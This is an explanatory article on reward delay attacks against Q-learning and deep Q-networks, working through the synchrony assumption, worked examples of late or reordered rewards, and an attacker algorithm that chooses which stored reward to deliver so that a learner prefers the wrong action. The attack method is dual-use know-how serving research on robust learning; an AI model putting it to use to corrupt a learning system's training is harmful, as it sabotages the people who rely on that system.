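# Reward delay attacks on Q-learning and the assumption that rewards arrive on time

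## What does Q-learning assume about when rewards arrive?

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action and that scores the result. For example, when a car learns to keep its lane, the program reads the car's situation at every step and picks a steering angle. The reward depends on how far the car is from the centre of the lane and which way it points. Unlike the score in a computer game, which already exists inside the machine, this reward has to be computed by other software from camera images, satellite positioning and motion sensors, which takes time.

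Suppose the car steers towards the kerb at step 10, but the software doesn't finish computing the penalty until step 13, when the car is already steering back to the middle. If the learning program pairs the newest reward with the newest action, it assigns a genuine penalty for drifting to the action that corrects the drift.

Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) turned this mix-up into an attack in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they give lane following as an example of a task at risk. Their attacker controls when rewards reach the program but cannot change the rewards themselves. In experiments on two Atari games, this was enough to stop a common form of Q-learning from learning to play. They argue that the attack exploits a weakness in most reinforcement learning algorithms, which "implicitly assume strong synchrony".

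The *learner* is the program being trained. It learns from *transitions*, records that each contain a state, the learner's action in that state, a reward, and the next state. The *synchrony assumption* is the unstated premise that the action in a transition earned the reward recorded with it. *Mispairing* means storing a genuine reward with the wrong state and action.

### States, actions and Q-values

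Q-learning works on a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and an expected reward $r(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that follow, shrinking the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

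$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps later counts for about 0.35 now.

The Q-function gives the expected value of this sum for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

A learner that had these numbers could act optimally with no further planning, by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

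Older methods could compute them, but only if every probability and reward in the process was already known. Christopher Watkins, who devised Q-learning, recalls in *Turing Award 2025*, a page of reminiscences, that he read about those methods in a 1962 book and then asked what a small animal could learn if it lived inside such a process without knowing its structure. The animal he imagined observes the state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and then finds itself in the next state. Q-learning keeps this order, with the reward arriving after the action and before the next state.

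### The reward's place in the update

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set the algorithm out as a loop around a table with one entry for every state and action. After each step the learner changes one entry:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the bracketed term is 3.7 and the new entry is 2.17.

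The synchrony assumption is built into the symbol $r_t$, whose subscript marks both the step whose action earned the reward and the step at which the learner receives it. One subscript is enough when these are the same step. If rewards arrive $d$ steps late and the learner uses each one as it arrives, the update combines $r_{t-d}$ with $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$. The learner can still compute the update, because the formula has no term for which step earned the reward.

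(Notation can confuse matters here. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes $R_{t+1}$ for the reward due to the action at time $t$, since it treats the next reward and the next state as "jointly determined". A reward that turns up together with the next state is on time under either convention.)

The dependence is easier to see in Watkins and Dayan's proof that the table converges to $Q^*$ than in the formula. They represent each step of experience as a card that records the state, action, next state, reward and learning rate. The deck defines an artificial decision process. A player who takes action $a$ in state $x$ goes down through the deck looking for cards that match both, and tosses a biased coin at each match to decide whether to use it. When the toss succeeds, the player collects the reward on that card and moves to its next state. The learner's current Q-values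 are exactly the optimal values of this artificial process. As the deck grows, the process comes to resemble the real one, so its optimal values approach the real ones.

That last step works because, in the proof's words, the "raw data are unbiased". The rewards on the cards for a given state and action must average out to the true mean reward for that state and action, which may not happen if the cards carry other actions' rewards. The theorem's stated conditions do not mention this danger. They require bounded rewards, infinite repetition of every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). They all presuppose that each card already has the right reward on it.

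The proof also doesn't require the cards to form a continuous run of experience, so the next state on one card need not be the starting state on the following one. A learner could therefore hold a card back until its reward arrived. This would only delay learning, as long as each card was correct.

### Deep Q-networks and the replay buffer

A table is hopeless for a task like an Atari game, where the state is a picture and the number of possible pictures is enormous. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) put a neural network in the table's place and trained it from raw pixels. The result, the deep Q-network or DQN, is the kind of learner that Sarkar and colleagues attacked. The network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training reduces the squared gap between its prediction and the same kind of target as before:

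$$L(\theta) = \left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a';\theta^-) - Q(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right)^2$$

The parameters $\theta^-$ belong to an older copy of the network. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) describes the usual method, in which the learner updates this copy only periodically to keep the values from oscillating. The reward appears next to $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, as it did in the table update.

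DQN stores recent transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small batches drawn from it at random, rather than on each transition as it happens. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, had already tested experience replay as a way to speed up Q-learning. Replay also helps DQN because neighbouring frames of a game look much alike, and a network trained on them in order learns badly. It is still standard, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches DQN with a section on learning from "remembered transitions".

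With a replay buffer, the learner pairs each reward with an action when it stores the transition. Random sampling later changes the order of the transitions but not their contents, so replay cannot correct a reward stored with the wrong action. It may well make the error worse. *CytonRL* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for DQN, lists as one advantage of replay that each step of experience can be used in many updates, but this also applies to steps stored with the wrong reward.

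### Why simulators hide the assumption

Most people who train such a learner never have to think about any of this, because the simulator does the pairing for them. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper on a widely used library of training environments, gives the whole exchange in one line of code:

`ob1, rew0, done0, info0 = env.step(a0)`

The program passes an action to the step function and gets back the next observation, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of the game. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which documents the library's successor, explains that the function draws the next state from the transition probabilities, computes the reward from the old state, the action and the new state, and returns that reward with the new observation. Calling this function is also the only way to move the simulation forward, so the simulation cannot move on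 before the reward is computed, and a learner that calls the function in the ordinary way cannot receive the reward late. Newer environments such as *VisGym* (2026), a suite for models that work with images and text, also return the observation and reward together.

A car keeps moving while its camera software processes the last frame, so the code has to match each reward to the right action. If it matches them by the time of the original event, the synchrony assumption holds however slow the software is. If it uses whichever reward arrived last, the assumption holds only while the software keeps up. The assumption therefore depends partly on engineering, and the surrounding code can break it even when the algorithm is sound.

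In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a time step need not be a fixed interval of real time, and the reward is computed outside the agent, in the environment. Both choices are sensible, but they leave no room in the formal framework for a reward that exists but has not yet arrived. One of the chapter's examples, a vat of bacteria under automatic control, allows the sensor readings in the state to be "filtered and delayed", but it does not mention delay in the rewards, which are moment-by-moment measures of how fast the vat makes the useful chemical.

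Sarkar and colleagues ran their own experiments in OpenAI Gym, where they had to delay rewards artificially by putting an attacker between the game and the learner. Their results are therefore evidence about how late rewards affect a learner, but not about how often a real car or robot would receive rewards late, which depends on its software.

### Two meanings of "delayed reward"

*Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), the doctoral thesis in which Watkins introduced Q-learning, deals with rewards that come long after the actions that earned them, not rewards that are delivered late. A chess player may make the winning move twenty moves before the win. The reward still comes on time, at the end of the game, and the difficulty is working out which earlier moves deserve the credit.

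Q-learning was built for that, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a learner passes through three states in order, A, B and C, with one action in each. It gets a reward of 1 for the step out of C and nothing for the other steps. All the Q-values start at zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and, for simplicity, $\alpha = 1$.

| After walk | Q at A | Q at B | Q at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
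| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each update changes only the value of the action just taken, using the estimate for the next state, so the value moves back one state per walk. VisGym's environments are an extreme case of this delay, since every step before the last returns a reward of zero and the last returns the whole score. Yet the call that executes an action also returns that action's reward, even when the reward is zero.

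If the reward of 1 for leaving C arrives late, during the next walk as the learner is leaving A, the update credits A with it. Q-learning cannot undo this, partly because a learner that has forgotten the earlier situation cannot match a late reward to it. This short memory had counted in the method's favour. Watkins notes in the abstract of his thesis, which is about how animals might learn, that the animal need not "remember situations and actions for more than a short period of time".

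Q-learning can handle a late reward as an ordinary long-term consequence of an action when the current state includes enough information about the earlier state and action. Suppose every reward arrives exactly three steps late. The reward that arrives now then depends on the state and action of three steps ago. If the current state does not include that information, the Markov condition fails, and Q-learning's backward spread of values may not link the reward to the action that caused it. In driving, for example, lane position and heading do not reveal which way the driver steered three steps ago.

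### "Synchronous" and "asynchronous" Q-learning

The literature on Q-learning uses the word "synchronous" heavily, and nearly always for something else. In that literature a synchronous method updates every entry of the Q-table at each iteration, and an asynchronous one updates only some of them. *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws exactly this contrast and calls ordinary Q-learning asynchronous, since a learner that moves through the world can update only the entry for the state and action it has just tried. An asynchronous Q-learner in this sense still makes the synchrony assumption in full. (Gymnasium adds a further use of the word. Its "Sync" and "Async" modes run several copies of an environment one after another or in separate processes.)

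The paper most likely to mislead on this point is Tsitsiklis (1994), *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, because it does prove that Q-learning converges with out-of-date information. Tsitsiklis had in mind a large parallel computer on which many processors update different parts of the Q-table, each perhaps working from old copies of the parts that belong to others. He writes the problem in terms of costs to minimise. With rewards in their place, his update for state $i$ and action $u$ is

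$$Q_{iu} \leftarrow Q_{iu} + \alpha\left(r_{iu} + \gamma \max_{v} \tilde{Q}_{s'v} - Q_{iu}\right),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the tilde marks values that may be old. They may be very old. The proof puts no upper limit on their age, and asks only that the learner eventually discard any given piece of old information. DQN's older network copy $\theta^-$ is stale in much the same way, although the theorem covers tables and does not extend to neural networks.

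Tsitsiklis's theorem allows Q-values to be out of date, but it does not model delayed rewards. He defines the cost in each update as a random sample of the immediate cost "if action u is applied at state i", so the reward matches the action by definition. His time variable $t$ only counts updates and, as he remarks, need not relate to real time, so the delays in his model are delays in passing Q-values between processors.

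The proof also fails if a reward is paired with the wrong state and action. It splits each update into a part that pulls the estimate towards the right value and a noise term, and it requires the noise to average zero given everything that happened before. When the reward is correctly paired, the noise is the difference between one sample and its mean, plus a similar term for the random next state, so the requirement holds. If the reward used to update state $i$ and action $u$ comes from another state $j$ and action $v$, the noise averages $r(j,v) - r(i,u)$, so the requirement fails unless the two expected rewards are equal. More training averages out the random part of the noise, but the gap between the expected rewards stays in the estimate.

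## What does a late reward do to the values Q-learning learns?

Q-learning can still converge when the errors in its rewards never average out. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves which values it converges to under reward poisoning, an attack on training that changes the values of rewards. In the simpler of the paper's two models, each iteration has a probability $\varepsilon$ of replacing the genuine rewards with rewards from a distribution that the attacker picks. This probability, called the corruption fraction, must be below one half.

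Write $\tilde r(s,a)$ for the mean of all the rewards that the learner records for action $a$ in state $s$, whether genuine or false. Maity and Mitra's theorem is that, with probability 1, the table of Q-values converges to the only solution of

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a').$$

This is the equation for $Q^*$ with $\tilde r$ in place of $r$. Its right-hand side is a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one table of Q-values into another, and $\tilde Q$ is its fixed point, the table it leaves unchanged. The proof is short because a learner with altered rewards is running ordinary Q-learning on a decision process with the same states, actions and transitions but with rewards $\tilde r$. The usual convergence theorem applies to that process, so the learner converges to the optimal values for the altered rewards.

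The wrong rewards can make the worse action look better. In one of Maity and Mitra's examples, a state offers two actions with equally good prospects afterwards, and one pays $d$ while the other pays $-d$. Take $d = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the attacker's false rewards are $-29$ for the good action and $29$ for the bad one, the recorded means are $0.9 - 2.9 = -2$ and $-0.9 + 2.9 = 2$, and the learner prefers the bad action. Larger false rewards push the learned values as far from the truth as the attacker likes. (The same two authors designed a robust version of Q-learning in response, which Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, extended to a learner that follows a single run of experience.)

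An attacker who can only delay rewards cannot produce a reward of 29 in a task whose rewards are 1 and $-1$. The recorded mean $\tilde r$ lies between the smallest and largest genuine rewards, so no Q-value can be wrong by more than the gap between them divided by $1-\gamma$. But the attacker can pair every reward with the wrong state and action, which far exceeds a corruption fraction of one half.

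### A constant delay

Maity and Mitra do not consider late rewards, so the application of their theorem below and its worked examples do not come from their paper.

Suppose every reward arrives exactly $d \ge 1$ steps late, while the states arrive on time. At step $t$, the learner then records $r_{t-d}$ with $s_t$ and $a_t$. Suppose also that the learner follows a fixed policy that picks each action from the current state alone, for instance by tossing a coin.

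When the learner reaches $s_t$, it has already earned $r_{t-d}$. Its next action, $a_t$, depends only on $s_t$ and on chance. Someone who knows $s_t$ therefore learns nothing more about the late reward by finding out $a_t$ as well, and

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t-d} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a] = \mathbb{E}[r_{t-d} \mid s_t = s].$$

Call this last average $\bar r_d(s)$. Putting it into the fixed-point equation gives

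$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \bar r_d(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a').$$

The reward term no longer contains $a$, so all the actions in a state get the same immediate reward on average. The learner can tell them apart only by the states they lead to.

Maity and Mitra's proof doesn't quite cover this case. It assumes that the learner gets a fresh, independent sample for every state and action at each iteration, but when a learner moves through the world, its late rewards depend on where it has just been. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) fits better. It proves convergence to the same kind of fixed point along a single run, even when the process is not Markov. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and the learner must keep returning to every state-action pair.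 For each pair, the average recorded cost (the paper minimises costs) and the frequencies of the next states must settle to limits. The learning rate for a pair must shrink as one over one plus the number of visits. A constant delay meets the conditions on averages if the policy is fixed and the learner can get from any state to any other. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves a similar limit for a learner with a fixed randomised policy.

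Unlike an ordinary mean reward, the late average $\bar r_d(s)$ also depends on which states and actions usually come before $s$, and therefore on the policy the learner follows while it collects data. Two learners in the same environment can end up with different values because they explored differently, whereas with punctual rewards Q-learning reaches the same $Q^*$ under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

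### A task in which the delay hides the better action

Suppose a task has a single state and two actions, where action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The true value of A is the discounted return from always taking it, $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. The true value of B is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the agent gets no reward for one step and then takes A forever.

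If every reward arrives one step late and the learner chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin, half of the rewards that arrive are 1 and half are 0, whichever action the learner is taking at the time. The mean recorded reward is therefore 0.5 for both actions. Since both actions lead back to the same state, both values solve $\tilde Q = 0.5 + 0.9\,\tilde Q$, so both equal 5.

The learned values now give no reason to prefer A. When the learner stops exploring and takes the action with the higher estimated value, which action it takes depends on random error in the estimates. More training reduces that error but doesn't separate the two values. A longer delay changes nothing because the coin tosses are independent. The values also stay equal if the learner favors one action. For example, if it picks A nine times out of ten, both values become 9.

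### A task in which the delay does no harm

In many tasks the reward depends only on the state that an action leads to. Write it as $\rho(s')$. After a one-step delay, the reward that arrives in state $s$ is the reward for having reached $s$, so $\bar r_1(s) = \rho(s)$. The fixed point is then

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma\, Q^*(s,a).$$

Substitution confirms this. The best value in the next state becomes $\rho(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$, which averages to $Q^*(s,a)$ over the possible next states. The fixed-point equation then gives back $\rho(s) + \gamma\, Q^*(s,a)$. Every action in state $s$ gets the same extra amount $\rho(s)$, and every difference between actions shrinks by the factor $\gamma$. The ranking of actions stays the same, so a learner that takes the highest-valued action behaves optimally.

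The one-state task becomes a task of this kind if someone adds a lamp that shows the last action taken. There are now two states, "lamp shows A" and "lamp shows B". Reaching the former pays 1 and reaching the latter pays 0. With a one-step delay the values are:

| State | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp shows A | 10 | 9.1 |
| Lamp shows B | 9 | 8.1 |

A's value exceeds B's by 0.9 in both states, compared with 1 if rewards arrived on time. The rewards and the delay are the same as before. The result differs because the lamp shows the learner which reward is about to arrive.

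The lamp doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it shows the wrong action with probability $q$, and the learner again explores by tossing a coin. The fixed-point equation then gives A an advantage of $0.9\,(1-2q)^2$ over B:

| How often the lamp is wrong | Advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 |
| 10% of the time | 0.58 |
| 20% of the time | 0.32 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |

A lamp that is wrong half the time carries no information, and the task is back to the tie between A and B.

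A delay of $d$ steps also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged if the current state always shows which reward is about to arrive. The learned value of an action is then the discounted sum of the $d$ rewards that the learner has earned but not yet received, plus $\gamma^d Q^*(s,a)$. The outstanding rewards are the same for every action, so they don't affect the ranking, but the factor $\gamma^d$ shrinks the gaps between action values more as the delay grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of eight steps, the gaps fall to 43% of their true size, so random error can more easily exceed them during training.

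Lane following, Sarkar and colleagues' example, is close to the harmless case when delays are short. The learner's state would normally include the position and heading that determine the reward, so a reward that arrives one step late is based on the position the learner currently observes. As the delay grows, it becomes harder to infer from the car's current position where it was when it earned the reward.

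### When the later state points to the wrong reward

The one-state task makes a constant delay look like a simple loss of information, which leaves the learner indifferent. It can be worse than that. Consider a task with four states:

- In state 1, action A pays 1 and leads to state 3, while action B pays 0 and leads to state 4.
- In state 2, the only action pays 5 and leads to state 4.
- States 3 and 4 pay nothing, and from either one the learner moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

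Future rewards are the same from states 3 and 4, so the right choice in state 1 is A, which is better by exactly 1. If rewards arrive one step late, the reward received in state 3 is always 1, while the reward received in state 4 is 0 if the learner came from state 1 and 5 if it came from state 2. If the learner picks A or B with equal probability in state 1, it reaches state 4 from state 2 twice as often as from state 1, so the average late reward there is $10/3$. The learner therefore values A below B by $0.9 \times (10/3 - 1) = 2.1$.

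The learner has learned to take B to collect a reward of 5 that B does not cause. More training only makes the estimate more precise, and using a different fixed policy doesn't correct it. If the learner takes B with probability $p$ in state 1, the average late reward is $5/(1+p)$ in state 4, which is at least 2.5, and still 1 in state 3, so the learner prefers B for every $p$.

A constant delay thus does harm when the later state no longer shows which reward is due. If that state gives no information at all, as in the one-state task, Q-learning learns equal values for the actions. If other histories that end in the same state led to larger or smaller rewards, it can rank the wrong action highest.

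### Random and chosen reordering

A constant delay makes every reward late, but when rewards arrive in random order, some arrive on time by chance. Suppose that in the one-state task each recorded reward is a random pick from the latest eight, including the one just earned. The learner then records the right reward one time in eight. The recorded mean is $\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac78 \times 0.5 = 0.5625$ for A and $\tfrac78 \times 0.5 = 0.4375$ for B. The learned values are about 5.63 for A and 5.5 for B, so the learner would eventually prefer A, but by only an eighth of the true margin.

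The learner needs many more tries to detect that small margin. Each action always gives the same reward, so when rewards arrive on time, one try of each is enough to tell them apart. After the shuffling, the learner records a mix of ones and zeros for both. If we treat its picks as independent, it would need roughly 125 tries of each action before the gap between the two averages reached twice its standard error.

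Campbell's *Multiple Model Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Poissonian Time Delays* compares ordinary Q-learning with an extension that also learns about the delay. Rewards in the tests were randomly delayed and could arrive out of order or overlap. The extension did better in a grid world, in a robot simulator and on a real e-Puck, a small wheeled robot. This is evidence that naive pairing hurts performance under random delays, although the comparison does not show how close ordinary Q-learning came to failing outright.

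An attacker who can see the learner's current action and choose which recent reward to deliver can make $\tilde r$ depend on the action again, in whichever direction suits the attack. In the one-state task, this attacker would deliver a 0 whenever the learner takes A and a 1 whenever it takes B. As long as the attacker always has the needed reward stored, Q-learning learns B's true value for A and A's true value for B.

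| How rewards arrive in the one-state task | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | 9 |
| All one step late | 5 | 5 |
| Random pick from the latest eight | 5.63 | 5.5 |
| Chosen against the learner | 9 | 10 |

Sarkar and colleagues' experiments are partly consistent with this picture. In their targeted attacks, which aimed to make the learner end up taking particular actions, chosen rewards worked far better than either a fixed delay or random delivery. This is expected, since neither of the cruder methods depends on the attacker's target. In their untargeted attacks, which aimed only for a low score, all the methods did about equally well. This doesn't follow from the table, because random delivery leaves the learner a small margin in the right direction. However, their learner may not have had enough training episodes to find such a margin.

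### Changing policies, replay and neural networks

The derivation assumes a fixed policy, but real learners change their policy as they learn, which can help them choose the right action. Suppose the learner in the one-state task with a one-step delay usually takes the action with the higher value, but picks between the two at random on one step in ten. While A is ahead, 95% of the late rewards are 1, and both values move towards 9.5. If random error then puts B ahead, 95% of the late rewards are 0, and both values start to fall towards 0.5. B's value falls faster because the learner now takes B on most steps and so updates it more often, and A is soon ahead again. The learner therefore takes the right action most of the time, whereas a fixed policy would have left the two values tied.

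A replay buffer can have a similar effect because it mixes transitions from different policies. Suppose half the buffer comes from a period when the learner took A on 95% of steps, and half from a period when it took B on 95% of steps. Most transitions with A come from the first period, when most rewards were 1. The late rewards stored with A therefore average 0.905 and those stored with B average 0.095, which restores most of the true difference.

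Both rescues work because the learner repeats the same action for much longer than the delay, so a late reward usually lands on another instance of the action that earned it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) describes a method for one-state problems that deliberately repeats actions for this reason. Neither rescue helps in the four-state task, because the average late reward is higher in state 4 than in state 3 under every policy, and therefore also in any mixture of old and new data. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, the learner's policy changed throughout training and it used replay, but a fixed delay of eight steps still kept it from learning either game.

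Mixed data can also cause errors of its own in the learned values. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) analyses a different kind of delay, in which the learner gets a single reward at the end of each interval of several steps and zeros before that. The reward depends on everything that happened during the interval, so the value learned for a state and action depends on what usually came earlier in the interval, and therefore on the past policies that filled the buffer. That value may be wrong for the learner's current policy.

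Han and colleagues also found a problem that remains when all the data come from the current policy, which they call "fixed point bias". In their example, the current policy is already optimal, but the values at the fixed point assign credit wrongly and lead the learner to replace it with a worse one. Their analysis covers actor-critic methods, which train a separate network to choose actions, and rewards for whole intervals rather than rewards shifted in time. Still, it gives reason not to expect the learner's own policy improvements to correct the values.

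Maity and Mitra's theorem and Kara and Yüksel's both apply to Q-values stored in a table, not to neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) studies Q-learning with linear approximation, where each Q-value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action. Such a learner generally fails to converge in a non-Markov process, with narrow exceptions. For example, it does converge if the features only sort states and actions into groups, which amounts to using a coarser table.

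According to the same paper, this is unsurprising because convergence can fail in ordinary Markov processes too. A deep Q-network therefore has no convergence guarantee even when rewards arrive on time, and its success in that case is known only from experience. The fixed-point equation describes the network's target when rewards are late, but it doesn't show that training reaches that target or that having the wrong target causes all of the network's failures under attack. The equation also applies only to updates that use one reward at a time, so learners that add up several rewards in each update need a separate calculation.

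### Why collecting costs late can leave the best policy unchanged

An older result seems to contradict all this. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, studied processes in which observations, actions or costs may be delayed. They argued that costs may be collected later than the step that caused them "as long as they are discounted properly", and used this idea to convert a process with constant or random delays into one without delays that differs from the original only in the size of its state space.

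A constant delay of $d$ steps multiplies every policy's discounted total by $\gamma^d$, so the policy that is best with punctual rewards is still best with late ones. In the one-state task with punctual rewards, the discounted total is 10 for always taking A and 0 for always taking B. If every reward comes one step later, the totals are 9 and 0. Discounting each reward from the step that earned it would remove the factor $\gamma^d$.

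Liotet restates a related result of theirs for a learner that sees each state late. At each step, the learner can be given either the reward of the old state it now sees or the expected reward of the present state it can't see yet. Both choices give the same optimal policies, because the first gives the same rewards as the second, some steps later.

The tie at 5 doesn't contradict Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's claim, which is about which policy is best and not what a particular learner will find. Q-learning doesn't compare the total rewards of whole policies, so a reward paired with the wrong action misleads it even though that reward still counts towards the right total. In the one-state task, always taking A remains the best policy, but a learner that pairs rewards with the newest action and chooses by coin toss learns the same value for both actions.

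Their larger state space also explains why the lamp works. The lamp adds the last action to the state, which is all a learner needs in that task when rewards are one step late. For a delay of $d$ steps, adding the last $d$ states and actions is enough. A naive learner uses the original, smaller state, so the reduction does not apply.

Liotet similarly distinguishes delays whose origin the learner knows from "anonymous" ones. If each late reward comes with a record of the step that earned it, the learner can eventually credit the right transition, and the delay has little effect on its final performance. Without that record, the learner has to work out which action earned the reward. Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning work on anonymous delays in tasks with a well-defined reward for every step, although Sarkar and colleagues' attack, published a year earlier, puts a learner in nearly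 that position.

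## How does a reward delay attack choose which reward to deliver?

In the one-state task, an attacker who delivered a 0 with every A and a 1 with every B reversed the learned values. In that calculation, the attacker could see the learner's current action and always had the right reward available. The attacker in Sarkar and colleagues' paper can see much more than the current action, but often won't have the right reward to deliver.

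### What the attacker can see and do

The attacker controls the scheduler, the software that sets the order in which a computer runs its tasks. One of those tasks is computing the reward from camera images, so running it late delays the reward. The attacker cannot change the reward's value and must either deliver each reward within δ steps or drop it. This limit is 8 steps in most of the experiments. Sarkar and colleagues impose it because longer delays might make the attack too obvious.

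At every step the attacker can read the learner's Q-network and its latest transition, but cannot write to the learner's memory. (An attacker with write access could replace the rewards outright and would have no need to delay them.)

Other reward poisoning attacks often assume the same read access. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), which attacks the controller of a wireless network, the attacker reads the outputs of the learner's two value networks and slightly changes the reward when they disagree. The attacker in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) needs less access: it sees only the states, actions and rewards, and knows nothing about the learner's algorithm or network. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a targeted attack that also treats the learner as a black box.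 But these attackers all change the values of rewards, so their success doesn't show that an attacker who can only delay rewards could hit chosen targets without reading the network.

Reading the Q-table seems to help an attacker more when the attacker can act more freely. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a Q-learner on a row of five states, with a small penalty for each move and a reward of 1 at the far end. The attacker wanted the learner to turn round at the near end and walk into the wall. One attack ignored the learner's Q-table and could change each reward by up to 0.2. The learner's values disagreed with the attacker's goal for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. A second attack, which used the Q-table and could change each reward by up to 1, cut this to about 30 steps. Because the limits differed, the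 Q-table can't account for the whole improvement. When Zhang and colleagues limited both kinds of attack to changes of 0.1, the ones that used the Q-table did no better than the others. An attacker who can only reorder genuine rewards may also have too little freedom to make full use of the Q-table.

### One step of the attack

The attacker keeps recent rewards in a reward store, which Sarkar and colleagues call its "disk". Their Algorithm 1 repeats the following steps:

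1. The learner takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the environment returns the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
2. The attacker reads this transition and puts $r_t$ into the store.
3. The attacker picks one reward from the store and delivers it in place of $r_t$. The learner saves the transition with that reward in its replay buffer.
4. The attacker removes the delivered reward from the store and drops any reward that has waited more than δ steps.
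5. The learner trains on a random batch from its replay buffer.
6. The attacker scores its choice and trains a Q-network of its own, which it uses to pick rewards in step 3.

Here are four steps in the one-state task, where A earns 1 and B earns 0. The attacker wants B to look better than A, and the store starts with one 0 and one 1.

| Step | Action | Reward earned | Store before delivery | Reward delivered | Store afterwards |
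|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The first three deliveries favor B. At step 4 the attacker has no 1s left and has to deliver a 0, which is the correct reward for B.

The paper's main text differs slightly from Algorithm 1. In the main text, the attacker picks a reward from the store before the new one enters, so every delivered reward is at least one step late. In Algorithm 1, the attacker may also deliver the newest reward on time.

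A larger gap is that the description doesn't explain how the store first fills. Each round of Algorithm 1 adds one reward and delivers one, so the store never grows. If it started empty, the newest reward would always be the only one available, and the attack would change nothing. The attacker presumably holds back some rewards at the start. The main text allows the attacker to wait instead of delivering, but Algorithm 1 has no such action. Expiry makes this worse, because each dropped reward shrinks the store by one until the attacker waits again.

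### The attacker's own decision process

The attacker can deliver each reward only once, and each delivery changes the learner's values, so each choice affects later ones. The attacker could simulate the learner's next update for every stored reward and deliver the one that does the most harm now, but this might use up a reward that would do more harm two steps later.

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) describes attacks on learning programs as control problems, much like steering a vehicle. The attacker steers the learner's model by choosing what data the learner receives, and the learning algorithm determines how the model responds.

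Sarkar and colleagues use the same idea. They point out that DQN training without experience replay is itself a Markov decision process, because the next Q-network depends only on the present one and the latest transition. The attacker's problem is then one too. Its state is

$$o_t = \big(Q_t,\ (s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1}),\ \mathcal{D}_t\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ lists the rewards in the store and how long each has waited. Its action is the choice of which reward to deliver.

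The learner in their experiments does use replay, however. Its next network depends on a random batch drawn from a large buffer, and $o_t$ does not include that buffer. A reward delivered now may have no effect until the learner samples it, perhaps thousands of steps later. Sarkar and colleagues' formulation of the attacker's problem is therefore only approximately a Markov decision process, and the attacker's own Q-learning is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

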